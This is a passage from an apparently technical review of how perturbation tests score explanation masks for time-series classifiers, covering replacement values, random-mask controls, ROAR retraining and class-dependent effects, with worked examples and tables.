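The version with zeros achieves about nine tenths of ExtrMask's improvement over Dynamask in both tests. This weakens Enguehard's main conclusion that the improvement comes from learning the replacement values. It doesn't prove that zeros are responsible, because ExtrMask and Dynamask also differ in how they limit mask size.

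Results differ between papers even when the replacement value is the same. ExtrMask's CE with zeros is 0.318 in the tests by Enguehard and by Liu and colleagues, but 0.485 in the test by Jang and colleagues. That difference of 0.167 is nearly as large as the 0.200 difference between averages and zeros in Enguehard's test. Feature Occlusion keeps 97.1% of the predictions in Enguehard's test and 99.1% in the test by Jang and colleagues, although Integrated Gradients gives similar results in both. Differences in the patient records and the trained networks may explain this variation.

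### When two replacements are the same test

Jang and colleagues also computed CPD on six real datasets, replacing 10% of the cells with averages or with zeros. The table shows four of these datasets. The scores for Wafer (sensor data from chip manufacturing) and Freezer (the power use of household freezers) are the same with averages as with zeros.

| Method | MIMIC-III, averages | MIMIC-III, zeros | Boiler, averages | Boiler, zeros | Wafer, either | Freezer, either |
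|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.250 | 0.597 | 1.259 | 1.578 | 0.674 | 0.409 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.250 | 0.522 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.485 | 0.397 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.243 | 0.549 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| ExtrMask | 0.154 | 0.305 | 0.338 | 0.400 | 0.202 | 0.176 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.127 | 0.227 | 0.262 | 0.349 | 0.018 | 0.143 |
| ContraLSP | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.408 | 0.496 | 0.121 | 0.176 |
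| TimeX++ | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.208 | 0.000 | 0.216 |

On MIMIC-III, replacing removed values with zeros instead of averages more than doubles the score of Integrated Gradients, from 0.243 to 0.549. The three gradient methods score higher than the others with either replacement, but their order changes. With zeros, TIMING leads Integrated Gradients by 0.048. With averages, it leads by 0.007 and ties with GradientSHAP, and each of these scores has a standard error of 0.015. In the test of 50 cells, TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients also shrinks, from 0.024 with zeros to 0.005 with averages. The evidence that TIMING outperforms Integrated Gradients on this task therefore comes mainly from the tests with zeros. On the boiler data, TIMING has a large lead over Integrated Gradients with both replacements.

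On Wafer and Freezer, the CPD scores of all seven methods match to three decimals under the two replacements, and so do their standard errors. The simplest explanation is that each series has an average of zero, so both replacements insert the same number and there was only one test. In that case, the match doesn't show that CPD is robust to the choice of replacement. Jang and colleagues don't say whether the series are normalised this way. A copying error could produce the same pattern, and computing the mean of each series would settle the question.

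Their results on Epilepsy, a set of short recordings of brain activity, fit the explanation. The scores from the two replacements differ by at most 0.003, as we would expect if the averages were close to zero but not exactly zero. In MIMIC-III, normalising each measure across patients still leaves individual patients with averages well above or below zero, so the two tests differ.

### Trying sixteen replacements

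Testing several replacements protects against relying on a bad one. According to Baer and colleagues, Schlegel and colleagues later compared 16 replacement strategies by counting how many predicted labels changed. On most datasets, no strategy changed the predicted label for more than about 60% of the series.

If one badly chosen value were the main problem, we would expect some of the 16 strategies to do much better than the rest. Their common ceiling suggests that something else kept many predictions from changing. It could be redundant information, masks that missed the important cells, or very confident predictions. Baer and colleagues investigate another possibility, that a replacement may resemble one of the classes. The count of changed labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

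*A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that a single perturbation strategy isn't enough to find a suitable explanation method. It proposes a "perturbation analysis card", which reports the series that changed class separately from those that didn't, along with which class they switched to and statistics on their importance scores. This is more useful than a single average because a researcher can check whether the replacement altered the series that kept their class.

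### Replacing whole segments

Replacing stretches of time instead of scattered cells deals with some of these failures, because a stretch can include both a value and the neighbours from which it could be reconstructed. According to Baer and colleagues, Serramazza and colleagues extended the evaluation method InterpretTime by replacing values in chunks and averaging the results over several replacement strategies. Averaging makes the score less dependent on any one strategy, but a strategy that leaves the information in place still lowers the average, so reporting the separate scores as well helps.

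Whether a chunk removes a whole pattern depends on where the chunk starts and ends. In the series 0, 0, 3, 6, 3, 0, 0, interpolating across the three cells of the pulse removes it completely. Interpolating across only the first 3 and the 6 gives 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, which still has a pulse. Similarly, a 12-hour chunk removes all 12 copies of the lactate reading only if it starts in the right hour. Longer chunks are less likely to miss part of the pattern, but they also remove more irrelevant cells, and the test doesn't show which part of the chunk mattered.

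*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) chooses which segments to replace by learning short characteristic patterns, called shapelets, and finding where they occur in a series. It replaces each matching segment with a straight line between its ends, because zeros and averages often create abrupt jumps at the edges. On heartbeat recordings with expert annotations, this interpolation gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.723, compared with 0.709 for zeros. The share of marked time steps that fell in the annotated regions, averaged over thresholds, differed more, at 0.840 for interpolation and 0.774 for zeros. These figures measure agreement with annotations of the heartbeat, which may differ from what the network used. They also concern the replacement used to build the mask, rather than one used to score it.

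The method also helps with redundancy, because it computes Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the segments could be restored one by one. Suppose either of two segments is enough to raise an alarm, so removing only one has no effect. Each segment is restored before the other in half of the orders and raises the alarm in those, so each gets a Shapley value of one half. To save computing time, Huang and colleagues consider only combinations of segments that are connected to the one they are scoring. Two redundant segments that are far apart in time may therefore never be absent together, and both could still appear unimportant.

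*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) builds on this approach. It uses the context of the whole series to choose segments, because the same pattern can mean different things in different series. It also interpolates across the missing segments to reduce jumps, and computes Shapley values from the original classifier's output. Everything outside the candidate segments keeps its original values. If a region outside them repeats the information in a candidate segment, the prediction can stay the same when that segment is removed, and the segment's Shapley value will be too low.

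## Lost information or an unfamiliar input

A replacement can mislead by leaving information behind, but also by giving the classifier an input unlike its training data. A classifier trained on intact heartbeats, for example, has not learned how to respond to one with a flat line through the middle. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the lost information, the unfamiliar input or both.

Suppose a network checks a machine's vibration signal, which has 100 time steps split into ten equal segments. A pattern in the third segment adds 4 to the log-odds of "normal", and the other nine segments add nothing. The network has also learned that a flat segment means a broken sensor, so it subtracts 8 from the log-odds if any segment is flat. Now we replace one segment with zeros, which makes it flat.

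| Segment replaced | Log-odds afterwards | Probability afterwards | Fall in probability | Fall if zeros only removed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.982 | – | – |
| the third | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.982 | 0.482 |
| any other | −4 | 0.018 | 0.964 | 0 |
| one at random (average) | – | – | 0.966 | 0.048 |

The correct mask, which marks the third segment, has a comprehensiveness of 0.982, while a mask that marks a random segment averages 0.966. Without the sensor rule, the correct mask would score ten times as high as the random one.

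Trained networks can behave like this too. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, report that in their first experiments a class probability could drop from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the changed values mattered. They then tested 23 replacements, including two deliberately bad ones that write in plus or minus 100 times the largest absolute value in the series. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines DS (the gap between the two removal orders), weighted towards the early steps, with how consistently the gap favours the mask across series.

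On FordA, a set of engine recordings, every method tested on a convolutional network had a DS of 0 with these extreme values. With the best replacement, the best method scored 0.451 and a random ranking scored 0.009. Both tests used the same masks and differed only in the replacement, yet Baer and colleagues read a DS of zero as a sign that a mask can't separate important from unimportant points.

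For the FordA network, the best replacement was padding, which repeats the last value before the removed stretch and so creates a flat line. This network evidently responds to flat lines differently from the imagined one, so whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the network as well as the data.

A score can also be near zero because the replacement changes the input too little. Šimić and colleagues found that two smoothing replacements did as badly as the extreme values or worse, on average across all their datasets and networks. Smoothing preserves the trends in a series, so the prediction may hardly change in either removal order, whereas extreme values make it collapse in both. Readers can tell these cases apart from the two perturbation curves, but not from the score alone.

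### Random masks as a control

The obvious control is to score many random masks on the same series with the same replacement, then subtract their average from the score of the mask being tested. In the sensor example, the correct mask beats the random average by 0.016, so nearly all of the 0.982 was background. DS is also 0.016 here.

The subtraction doesn't recover 0.434, the result a clean removal would have given. The sensor rule has already pushed the probability close to zero, so losing the real pattern as well can lower it only slightly more. On the log-odds scale, the control does match a clean removal in this example. The correct mask causes a fall of 12 and a random mask an average fall of 8.4. With a clean removal the falls would be 4 and 0.4, so the difference is 3.6 in both cases. But this works only because the sensor rule subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every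 damaged series. If the network ignored the rest of the signal whenever it found a flat segment, all masks would cause the same fall on any scale, and the control could show only that the test had failed.

The random masks also need the same shape as the real one. Suppose each of the ten steps in the third segment contributes 0.4 to the log-odds. A random mask that scatters ten single steps over the series creates no flat segment, and if one of those steps falls in the third segment, the probability drops by only 0.009. A mask that wrongly marks the seventh segment scores 0.964, which would look very good compared with scattered random masks but is slightly below average compared with random segments.

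One way to keep the shape is to slide the mask along the time axis, which preserves the chosen features and the length of each run. Another is to use a different patient's mask. Each choice limits what the control can test. If a mask is good because it picks out lactate, and lactate matters throughout the stay, the shifted masks will be about as good, so the comparison won't show that the original mask picked the right feature. I would therefore want both controls on hospital records, since a borrowed mask tests whether the explanation is specific to the patient and a shifted one tests whether it has the right hours.

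Comparing a saliency mask with random masks does not control for how extreme the replaced values are. Replacing a tall peak with zero creates a larger jump than replacing a value near zero. A method that marks the most extreme values will therefore create stranger inputs than a random mask of the same shape, even if the network doesn't use those values. A second control, from image research, helps with this. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) compared each method with an edge filter, which ranks pixels by how sharply the image changes there, without using the network. The equivalent for a time series would rank the cells by their distance from the replacement value. If a saliency method doesn't score better than this ranking, its score is not evidence that it found anything about the network.

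### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues developed these controls for ROAR (remove and retrain), a remedy that needs more computation. They computed a mask for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average value of each colour channel. They then trained a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measured its accuracy on the damaged test images. Because the new network was trained on images with grey patches, the patches are no longer unfamiliar inputs. If the mask is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

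They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, removing the top pixels at five fractions between 10% and 90%. They also ran a reverse test that kept the top pixels instead. Together, the tests took 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained on each.

Results for random pixels show how large the problem can be. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the network classified 76.68% of the intact test images correctly. When 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%.

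The original network's 76-point loss doesn't necessarily divide into 13 points from lost information and 63 from the unfamiliar input. The retrained network had a chance to learn how to classify images from a scattered tenth of their pixels, so its 13-point loss measures how much the images still reveal about the label. The original network may have relied on fine textures that the replacement destroyed, in which case missing information caused more than 13 points of its loss.

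Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that blocks negative gradients) all seemed to work without retraining, but under ROAR all three did worse than a random choice of pixels at every fraction removed, and no better than the edge filter. Two methods that use noisy copies of the image, one averaging the squared gradients and the other taking the variance of the gradients, did far better than random.

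The shape of the masks may account for part of this. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image, as did the random control. A retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels much more easily than it can replace a missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry attributions, which fits this explanation. Random blobs the size of an object would have been a fairer control for the two successful methods.

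#### A different model

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one the mask explains. Suppose a network uses lactate to predict whether a hospital patient will die, and ignores blood pressure, although blood pressure is correlated with lactate. A correct mask marks lactate. ROAR then removes lactate from every record and trains a new network, which can learn to use blood pressure instead. If it does, accuracy barely falls and the correct mask gets a poor score.

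Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model is different and that redundant inputs can hide an effect. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a mask, and that testing several fractions will reveal redundancy as a sudden drop once the last copy is gone. To support ROAR they built a test with 16 inputs, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0

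Here z determines the label, and a is a list of 16 weights, of which only the first four are nonzero. The noise η is shared by all 16 inputs, with weights d, and ε is separate noise in each input. They fitted a linear model and then removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove. They concluded that the test without retraining is wrong and ROAR is right.

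I think this example supports the objection at least as well. The shared noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, so a linear model must cancel it to recover z. The twelve "uninformative" inputs measure that noise well, and a least-squares fit will generally give them weight in order to subtract it. The fitted model therefore does use them, and when zeros replace them, the noise in the other inputs no longer cancels and accuracy falls for a legitimate reason. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone. ROAR correctly shows which inputs are needed to predict the label, but a faithful mask for the original model should have marked some of the inputs that ROAR treats as irrelevant.

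Retraining can also let the network infer the label from the mask itself. Suppose the class depends on whether a pulse occurs in the first or second half of a series, and a perfect mask marks the pulse. Replacing the pulse leaves a flat gap in the same place. The retrained network can learn the class from the gap's position and keep its accuracy at 100%, so the perfect mask seems worthless.

This could matter in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), which applied ROAR to brain recordings, with random relevance as a control. It used average relevance maps for each group of participants and each facial emotion. If the cells removed from a test recording depended on its emotion, a retrained classifier could recognise the emotion from the pattern of missing values. A random pattern drawn afresh for every recording wouldn't be a fair control,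 because it would lack the clue that an equally emotion-specific random pattern would carry.

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* avoids retraining on damaged data but still scores the mask on models other than the one being explained. It measures how much accuracy a committee of "referee" classifiers loses when the values marked by the mask are replaced. If the explained network relies on a spurious cue that the referees do not use, a mask that correctly exposes the cue will score badly. The referees were also trained on the original data, so the altered series are as unfamiliar to them as to the explained network.

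### Training on damaged series from the start

Training can instead expose a network to the replacement values before anyone explains the network. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) did this in InterpretTime, the evaluation framework in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. For each training batch, they drew a fraction between 0 and 80% and a block length between 1 and 7 steps, then overwrote that fraction of the series with blocks of random values from a standard normal distribution. When testing a mask, they wrote the same kind of noise into the cells it marked. They therefore scored the same network they had explained, which removes the main objection to ROAR.

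They tested six methods with three kinds of network on synthetic data, FordA and heart recordings (ECGs). Their main score is a form of AOPC that uses the relative fall in the predicted class's probability and replaces only cells with positive scores. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs, scored below a random ranking in four of the nine tests, which are shown in the table.

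| Network and data | Best method | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, synthetic | 0.554 | 0.291 | 0.302 |
| Convolutional, ECG | 0.465 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| Transformer, synthetic | 0.943 | 0.362 | 0.407 |
| Transformer, ECG | 0.619 | 0.150 | 0.156 |

Turbé and colleagues write that replacing the most relevant steps systematically causes a larger fall than replacing random ones, but that isn't true for KernelSHAP in these figures. KernelSHAP also scored only 0.005 in the FordA test by Šimić and colleagues, below their random ranking, so its weakness doesn't seem to come from one unlucky choice of replacement.

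The table also shows that the random control is still necessary after training on noise. On the synthetic data, random masks get more than half of the best score with the recurrent network. Some of that score is real, because a random mask also removes information that the network uses. But without the random row, a reader might think KernelSHAP's 0.362 with the transformer is a better result than the best method's 0.348 with the recurrent network on ECGs, where random masks scored only 0.088.

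Some of the fall could still come from unfamiliar inputs, because the damage in the test can have a different shape from the damage in training. Turbé and colleagues conclude that none of it can, which is too strong. The informative waves in their synthetic data last 100 steps, but the blocks damaged in training last at most seven. If each seven-step block had an independent 40% chance of being damaged, the chance that a given run of 14 blocks (98 steps) was entirely damaged would be 0.4^14, or about three in a million. At 80%, it would be about 4%. A mask that correctly marks a whole wave would therefore create an input that the network had rarely seen, while a scattered mask would create a familiar one.

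The training also changes what the network learns. If up to 80% of a series may be noise, a network does better by relying on many cells than on a few. The masks are then faithful to a network built for testing, so a hospital learns little from them about its existing network. Šimić and colleagues similarly object that the approach isn't realistic for choosing an explanation method for a model that has already been trained.

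Later users of InterpretTime have kept its score but dropped the noise training. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) trained its classifiers without the noise and checked whether the scores were stable across four replacements, two based on random noise and two on averages. Agreement among the four would suggest that the scores don't depend much on the choice of value. But all four could still be unfamiliar to the network, which is the problem the noise training addressed.

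#### Fine-tuning an existing network

F-Fidelity, a procedure by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes the trained classifier on randomly masked inputs before scoring any explanations, instead of retraining from scratch as ROAR does. Because the masks are random, their positions can't reveal the label the way they can in ROAR. The same fine-tuned network can also be used for every explanation method, so there is no need to train a new one for each method and fraction.

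The fine-tuned network still differs from the original, which matters in the sensor example. If we fine-tune on series with zeroed segments and their original labels, the network will learn that a flat segment no longer means a broken sensor. The test will then give the clean scores, 0.482 for the correct mask and 0 for a wrong segment. But the original network had learned the sensor rule, so for a series with a real sensor failure, a faithful mask should mark the flat segment. The fine-tuned network may no longer respond to that segment, in which case the correct mask would fail the test.

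Checking that accuracy on intact series is unchanged wouldn't detect this if sensor failures are rare. A better check is to compute masks for the network before and after fine-tuning and see whether they still mark the same cells.

### Replacements that resemble the data

The remaining option is to keep the network unchanged and substitute values that look natural. Liu and colleagues checked how natural the substitutes from their ContraLSP method are. They estimated the distribution of the original series with kernel density estimation, which builds a smooth density from a sample, and computed the log-likelihood of the altered series under it. They also computed the KL divergence between the altered and the original series. They ran two tests, one in which five time steps mattered and one in which five features did.

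| Replacement | Log-likelihood, five steps (higher is closer) | KL, five steps (lower is closer) | Log-likelihood, five features | KL, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −30.8 | 0.073 | −26.4 | 0.059 |
| Zero | −25.2 | 0.052 | −23.4 | 0.042 |
| ContraLSP | −23.3 | 0.039 | −22.7 | 0.039 |
| ExtrMask | −22.5 | 0.022 | −19.1 | 0.010 |

ContraLSP's fills are closer to the data than zeros or averages, but ExtrMask's are closer still. Liu and colleagues say this is because ExtrMask builds its fills from the current series alone, which can leave the original evidence in place. This limits what can be concluded from the whole table, because leaving the series unchanged would give a KL divergence of zero, the best possible result, without removing any evidence.

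ContraLSP has the opposite risk, because fills that resemble other series can add evidence for another class. In the four-cell toy classifier, cleanly removing the +3 cell lowers the probability to 0.269. Replacing it with a fill that contributes −3 lowers the probability to 0.018, and the extra drop comes from the evidence the fill added.

Likelihood is also a poor detector of flat stretches. For series of 50 independent values from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest for a completely flat series of zeros, at about e^25, or 72 billion, times that of a typical series. Yet random sampling would never produce a flat series, and it could easily be an unfamiliar input for a network. A row for unaltered series that weren't used to fit the density estimate would have shown what log-likelihood to expect from ordinary data.

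Liu and colleagues ran this check on synthetic regression data, where the model is a known formula rather than a trained network, so it can't show whether closer fills cause fewer spurious changes in a classifier's output. According to Šimić and colleagues, one study by Schlegel and colleagues recorded the Euclidean distance and cosine similarity between each altered series and its original. Closeness to the original doesn't show whether the altered series is a familiar input. For example, moving a narrow spike by one step produces an ordinary series that is a large Euclidean distance from the original. Flattening a quiet stretch changes the series by only a small distance but may trigger an alarm.

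Even a good measure of distance from the training data wouldn't be enough to choose a replacement. Šimić and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the same fetal heart recordings, and the replacement that best separated important from unimportant time steps differed between networks.

| Network | Best replacement | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | zero (tied with the series' mean) | 0.716 |
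| ResNet (convolutional) | the stretch just before the gap | 0.813 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | values from both sides of the gap | 0.772 |
| Multilayer perceptron | an even mix of the original and noise | 0.834 |
| Vision transformer | the series' mean (tied with zero) | 0.773 |

Different replacements worked best for the two convolutional networks, although both were about 95% accurate. Šimić and colleagues infer that the right choice depends on what a network has learned to rely on, so a generative model trained on the data may also supply unsuitable replacements.

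Their solution is to average the methods' rankings over many replacements, weighting each ranking by the square of the best score that any method achieved with that replacement. In their worked example, the best score is 0.049 with random noise and 0.451 with the series' mean, so the ranking from noise gets about 1% of the weight. A replacement that ruins every prediction therefore has little influence on the result. But a replacement can get a large weight because it suits a single method, such as one that computes its scores by overwriting cells in much the same way as the test does.

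## Scores that hold for one class and fail for another

A replacement value can also work for one class and fail for another. Suppose a network's log-odds for class 1 are the sum of the values in its four input cells, minus 3. It assigns the series (3, 3, 0, 0) to class 1 with probability 0.953, and the series (−2, −2, 0, 0) to class 0 with probability 0.999. In both series the first two cells support the prediction most, so a correct mask ranks them first. The table shows the probability of the predicted class as we replace cells with zeros.

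| Cells replaced | Class 1, most important first | Class 1, least important first | Class 0, most important first | Class 0, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

DS, the average gap between the two removal orders, is 0.453 for the class 1 series and 0.023 for the class 0 series, although both masks are correct. The network assigns a series of four zeros to class 0, so replacing values with zeros pushes every series towards class 0 and hardly changes the output for a series already in that class.

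Once a test has replaced every cell with the same number, all series are identical, so the network assigns them all to the same class. Any series that was already predicted to be in that class therefore has the same predicted class at the end of the curve as at the start. Stopping the test earlier may avoid this problem, but isn't guaranteed to.

Researchers first saw this effect in image classifiers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of photographs and found that a convolutional network's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They then removed the regions ranked highest by four sets of explanations: the network's own, those of a copy trained from a different random start, those of a different kind of network, and random ones. Removing the regions changed the predictions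 about equally often for all four sets. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan classifier that drifts towards "healthy" as parts of the scan are blacked out, even when the tumour is still visible.

### One responsive class and one unresponsive class

In February 2025, Baer and colleagues looked for the effect in time series. They trained two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. FordA and FordB (engine recordings) and Wafer have two classes each, and ElectricDevices (the power use of household appliances) has seven. They drew 300 test series per class and explained the predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Feature Occlusion and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies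 of the series.

They replaced values with zero, a local average, the original value with its sign flipped, the series' maximum minus the original value, or one of two kinds of random noise. They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2. In each test they replaced 2% of the series at a time, up to 50%, and computed DS.

FordB is the main example. With InceptionTime and the local average, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and Feature Occlusion scored well on class 1, but their scores for class 0 clustered tightly around zero. The published tables don't include the class averages below, so we calculate them from two figures in those tables, as the next part explains.

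| Method | Mean DS | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Occlusion | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.167 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.070 | −0.006 | −0.134 |
| Plain gradients | −0.071 | 0.016 | −0.158 |

The best and worst methods' scores differ by 0.348 on class 1 but by only 0.022 on class 0. Someone who tested only class 0 series would conclude that all five methods are about as good as a random ranking, and would put plain gradients first.

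Šimić and colleagues also note that the right replacement can depend on a series' class, and that an average can hide the fact that a method works for only one class. As a safeguard, they report the share of series with a positive score minus the share with a negative one. This helps when a method fails outright on one class, but it wouldn't reveal the problem in the four-cell example. Both scores are positive there, so the measure is 1, the best possible value, even though one score is about twenty times the other.

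### The class-adjusted score

Baer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for the difference between classes:

DS_c = mean DS − α·Δ, with Δ = ½·|DS₁ − DS₀|

DS₀ and DS₁ are the average scores of the two classes, and α sets the strength of the penalty between 0 and 1. They use the full penalty, α = 1. With equally many series from each class, the mean is half the sum of the class scores. Subtracting half their difference leaves the smaller of the two:

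DS_c = ½(DS₁ + DS₀) − ½|DS₁ − DS₀| = min(DS₀, DS₁)

So the class-adjusted score is the worse class's score. The better class's score is twice the mean minus the class-adjusted score. We used this to calculate the FordB averages above.

With more than two classes, Δ is half the average difference over all pairs of classes:

Δ = (1 / (C(C − 1))) Σ |DS_i − DS_j|, summed over all pairs i < j

C is the number of classes. When classes are equally sampled and the full penalty applies, the adjusted score is the average of the lower score in each pair of classes. With more than two classes, this can be much more lenient than taking the lowest class score. If one of two classes scores 0.3 and the other 0, the adjusted score is 0. If six of seven classes score 0.3 and the seventh 0, the mean is 0.257 and the adjusted score is still 0.214.

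The next table gives the results for Feature Occlusion with zeros. The last column is calculated from the other two and applies only to datasets with two classes.

| Dataset and network | Mean DS | Class-adjusted DS | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, ResNet | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, ResNet | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.106 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
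| Wafer, ResNet | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.263 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| ElectricDevices, ResNet | 0.271 | 0.226 | – |
| ElectricDevices, InceptionTime | 0.269 | 0.162 | – |

On FordA with InceptionTime, the score falls from 0.205 to −0.001. Nearly all of the apparent success came from one class, as it did in every other two-class row.

The smaller fall on ElectricDevices doesn't show that the effect is weaker there. Baer and colleagues warn that averaging over pairs may understate the effect. The classifier also assigns a series of zeros to only one of the seven classes, so the other six may still respond to perturbation. The ResNet figures match the case where one class scores zero and the other six score equally well, which would make the adjusted score five sixths of the mean, or 0.226. Other patterns could give the same number. For InceptionTime, the same pattern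 would give 0.224, but the actual score is 0.162, so the classes differ more than that.

Class proportions also affect the mean score, because most tests use the series as they come instead of sampling equally from each class. In Wafer's test set, 89.2% of the series belong to class 1. With the same masks and network, sampling in those proportions would raise the mean for InceptionTime from 0.278 to 0.483 if class 1 is the responsive class, or lower it to 0.073 if class 0 is.

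Baer and colleagues also found that the replacements with the best average scores often had the largest class differences. This is partly because, when the worse class scores about zero, the difference between the classes is about twice the mean, so a higher mean brings a larger difference. On FordA with InceptionTime and Feature Occlusion, subtracting from the maximum gave a mean of only 0.018, with one class again at zero. This replacement was just as lopsided as replacing values with zeros, but had less effect on the class that responded.

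Changing the constant did not solve the problem on FordA. For the same network and method, the class-adjusted score did not exceed 0.002 at any of the nine constants, and with a constant of −1.5 it was −0.106. The network may associate every constant with one class or the other. Alternatively, it may predict one class when it finds a fault pattern and the other by default. Replacing values with a constant can destroy such a pattern but can rarely create one, so series predicted as the default class would keep that prediction whichever constant was used.

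The class with the worse score sometimes does respond to the perturbation. On Wafer, InceptionTime's Feature Occlusion masks have class averages of 0.016 and 0.540 when cells are replaced with zeros. With noise matched to each series' mean and spread, the same masks score −0.419 for one class and 0.011 for the other. Depending on the class and the replacement values, a researcher could conclude that the method works very well, does nothing, or ranks the cells backwards.

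### A score for choosing the replacement

The class-adjusted score is not very useful for ranking methods. On FordA, with InceptionTime and zeros as the perturbation, SmoothGrad and Feature Occlusion have mean scores of 0.051 and 0.205, but their adjusted scores are 0.001 and −0.001, close to the zero expected from a random ranking. The penalty removes the contribution of the responsive class, which is the one that distinguished the two methods. Plain gradients do stand out, at −0.197, because they score worse on the responsive class than on the other.

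It is more useful for choosing a replacement value. In the four-cell example, a series filled with 0.75 lies on the network's decision boundary, because 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. The next table compares this value with 0 and 3, using the same two correct masks.

| Replacement | DS, class 1 | DS, class 0 | Mean | Class-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.453 | 0.023 | 0.238 | 0.023 |
| 0.75 | 0.422 | 0.113 | 0.267 | 0.113 |
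| 3 | 0.024 | 0.200 | 0.112 | 0.024 |

Replacing values with 3 reverses which class responds. Both classes respond with the neutral value, and the class-adjusted score distinguishes this value much more clearly than the mean does. On FordB with InceptionTime and Feature Occlusion, Baer and colleagues got their best adjusted score, 0.039, with a constant of 0.5, compared with 0.015 for zero and −0.076 for −1. Even 0.039 is low, so a better constant helped only a little.

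### Patterns in known places

A low score for one class could mean that the test fails for that class or that its masks are worse. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (June 2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by building series in which they knew where the pattern was.

Each series had 150 time steps of random noise, with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, both classes had a pattern 60 steps long, but it was twice as strong in class 1. In the other four, the strength was the same, but the pattern lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. Each dataset had 1,000 series for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, half from each class. ResNet and InceptionTime reached at least 90% accuracy on every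 dataset, except that InceptionTime reached 72% on the one where the classes differed in pulse strength.

Baer and colleagues explained the predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion. They computed DS by replacing steps one at a time, with either zeros or random noise, until they had replaced as many as the pattern contained. They also measured how well each mask located the pattern, using the area under the precision–recall curve, rescaled so that a random mask scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the pattern's length.

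Both scores differed between the classes on almost every dataset, so a difference in strength or length alone was enough to produce the effect. The score differences were smallest for level shifts. Baer and colleagues suggest that the methods mark the edges of a level shift instead of its whole length, which would lower both scores.

Averaged over networks and methods, the two scores favoured opposite classes in five of the eight datasets. The score based on the known answer was better for class 1, which has the stronger or longer pattern, in seven datasets, while DS was better for class 0 in six. Across individual series, the two scores were at most weakly correlated, with coefficients from −0.18 to 0.29 when computed for each dataset and class.

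Those averages hide a large difference between the two networks. If we leave out the level shifts and average over methods and replacements, the known answer favours class 1 in all six remaining datasets for both networks. DS disagrees with it in all six for ResNet, favouring class 0, but in only two for InceptionTime. The table shows how much the networks can differ, using Integrated Gradients on trends of different strength, with zeros as the replacement.

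| Network and class | Locating the pattern | DS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, weaker trend | 0.074 | 0.446 |
| ResNet, stronger trend | 0.278 | 0.051 |
| InceptionTime, weaker trend | 0.451 | −0.011 |
| InceptionTime, stronger trend | 0.588 | 0.718 |

For the weaker trend, the masks that barely locate the pattern have a DS of 0.446, while those that locate it far better have a DS just below zero. InceptionTime behaves as we might expect, since removing part of a strong trend makes it look like a weak one, while a weak trend stays weak. ResNet does the reverse, so knowing how the classes differ isn't enough to predict which one will respond.

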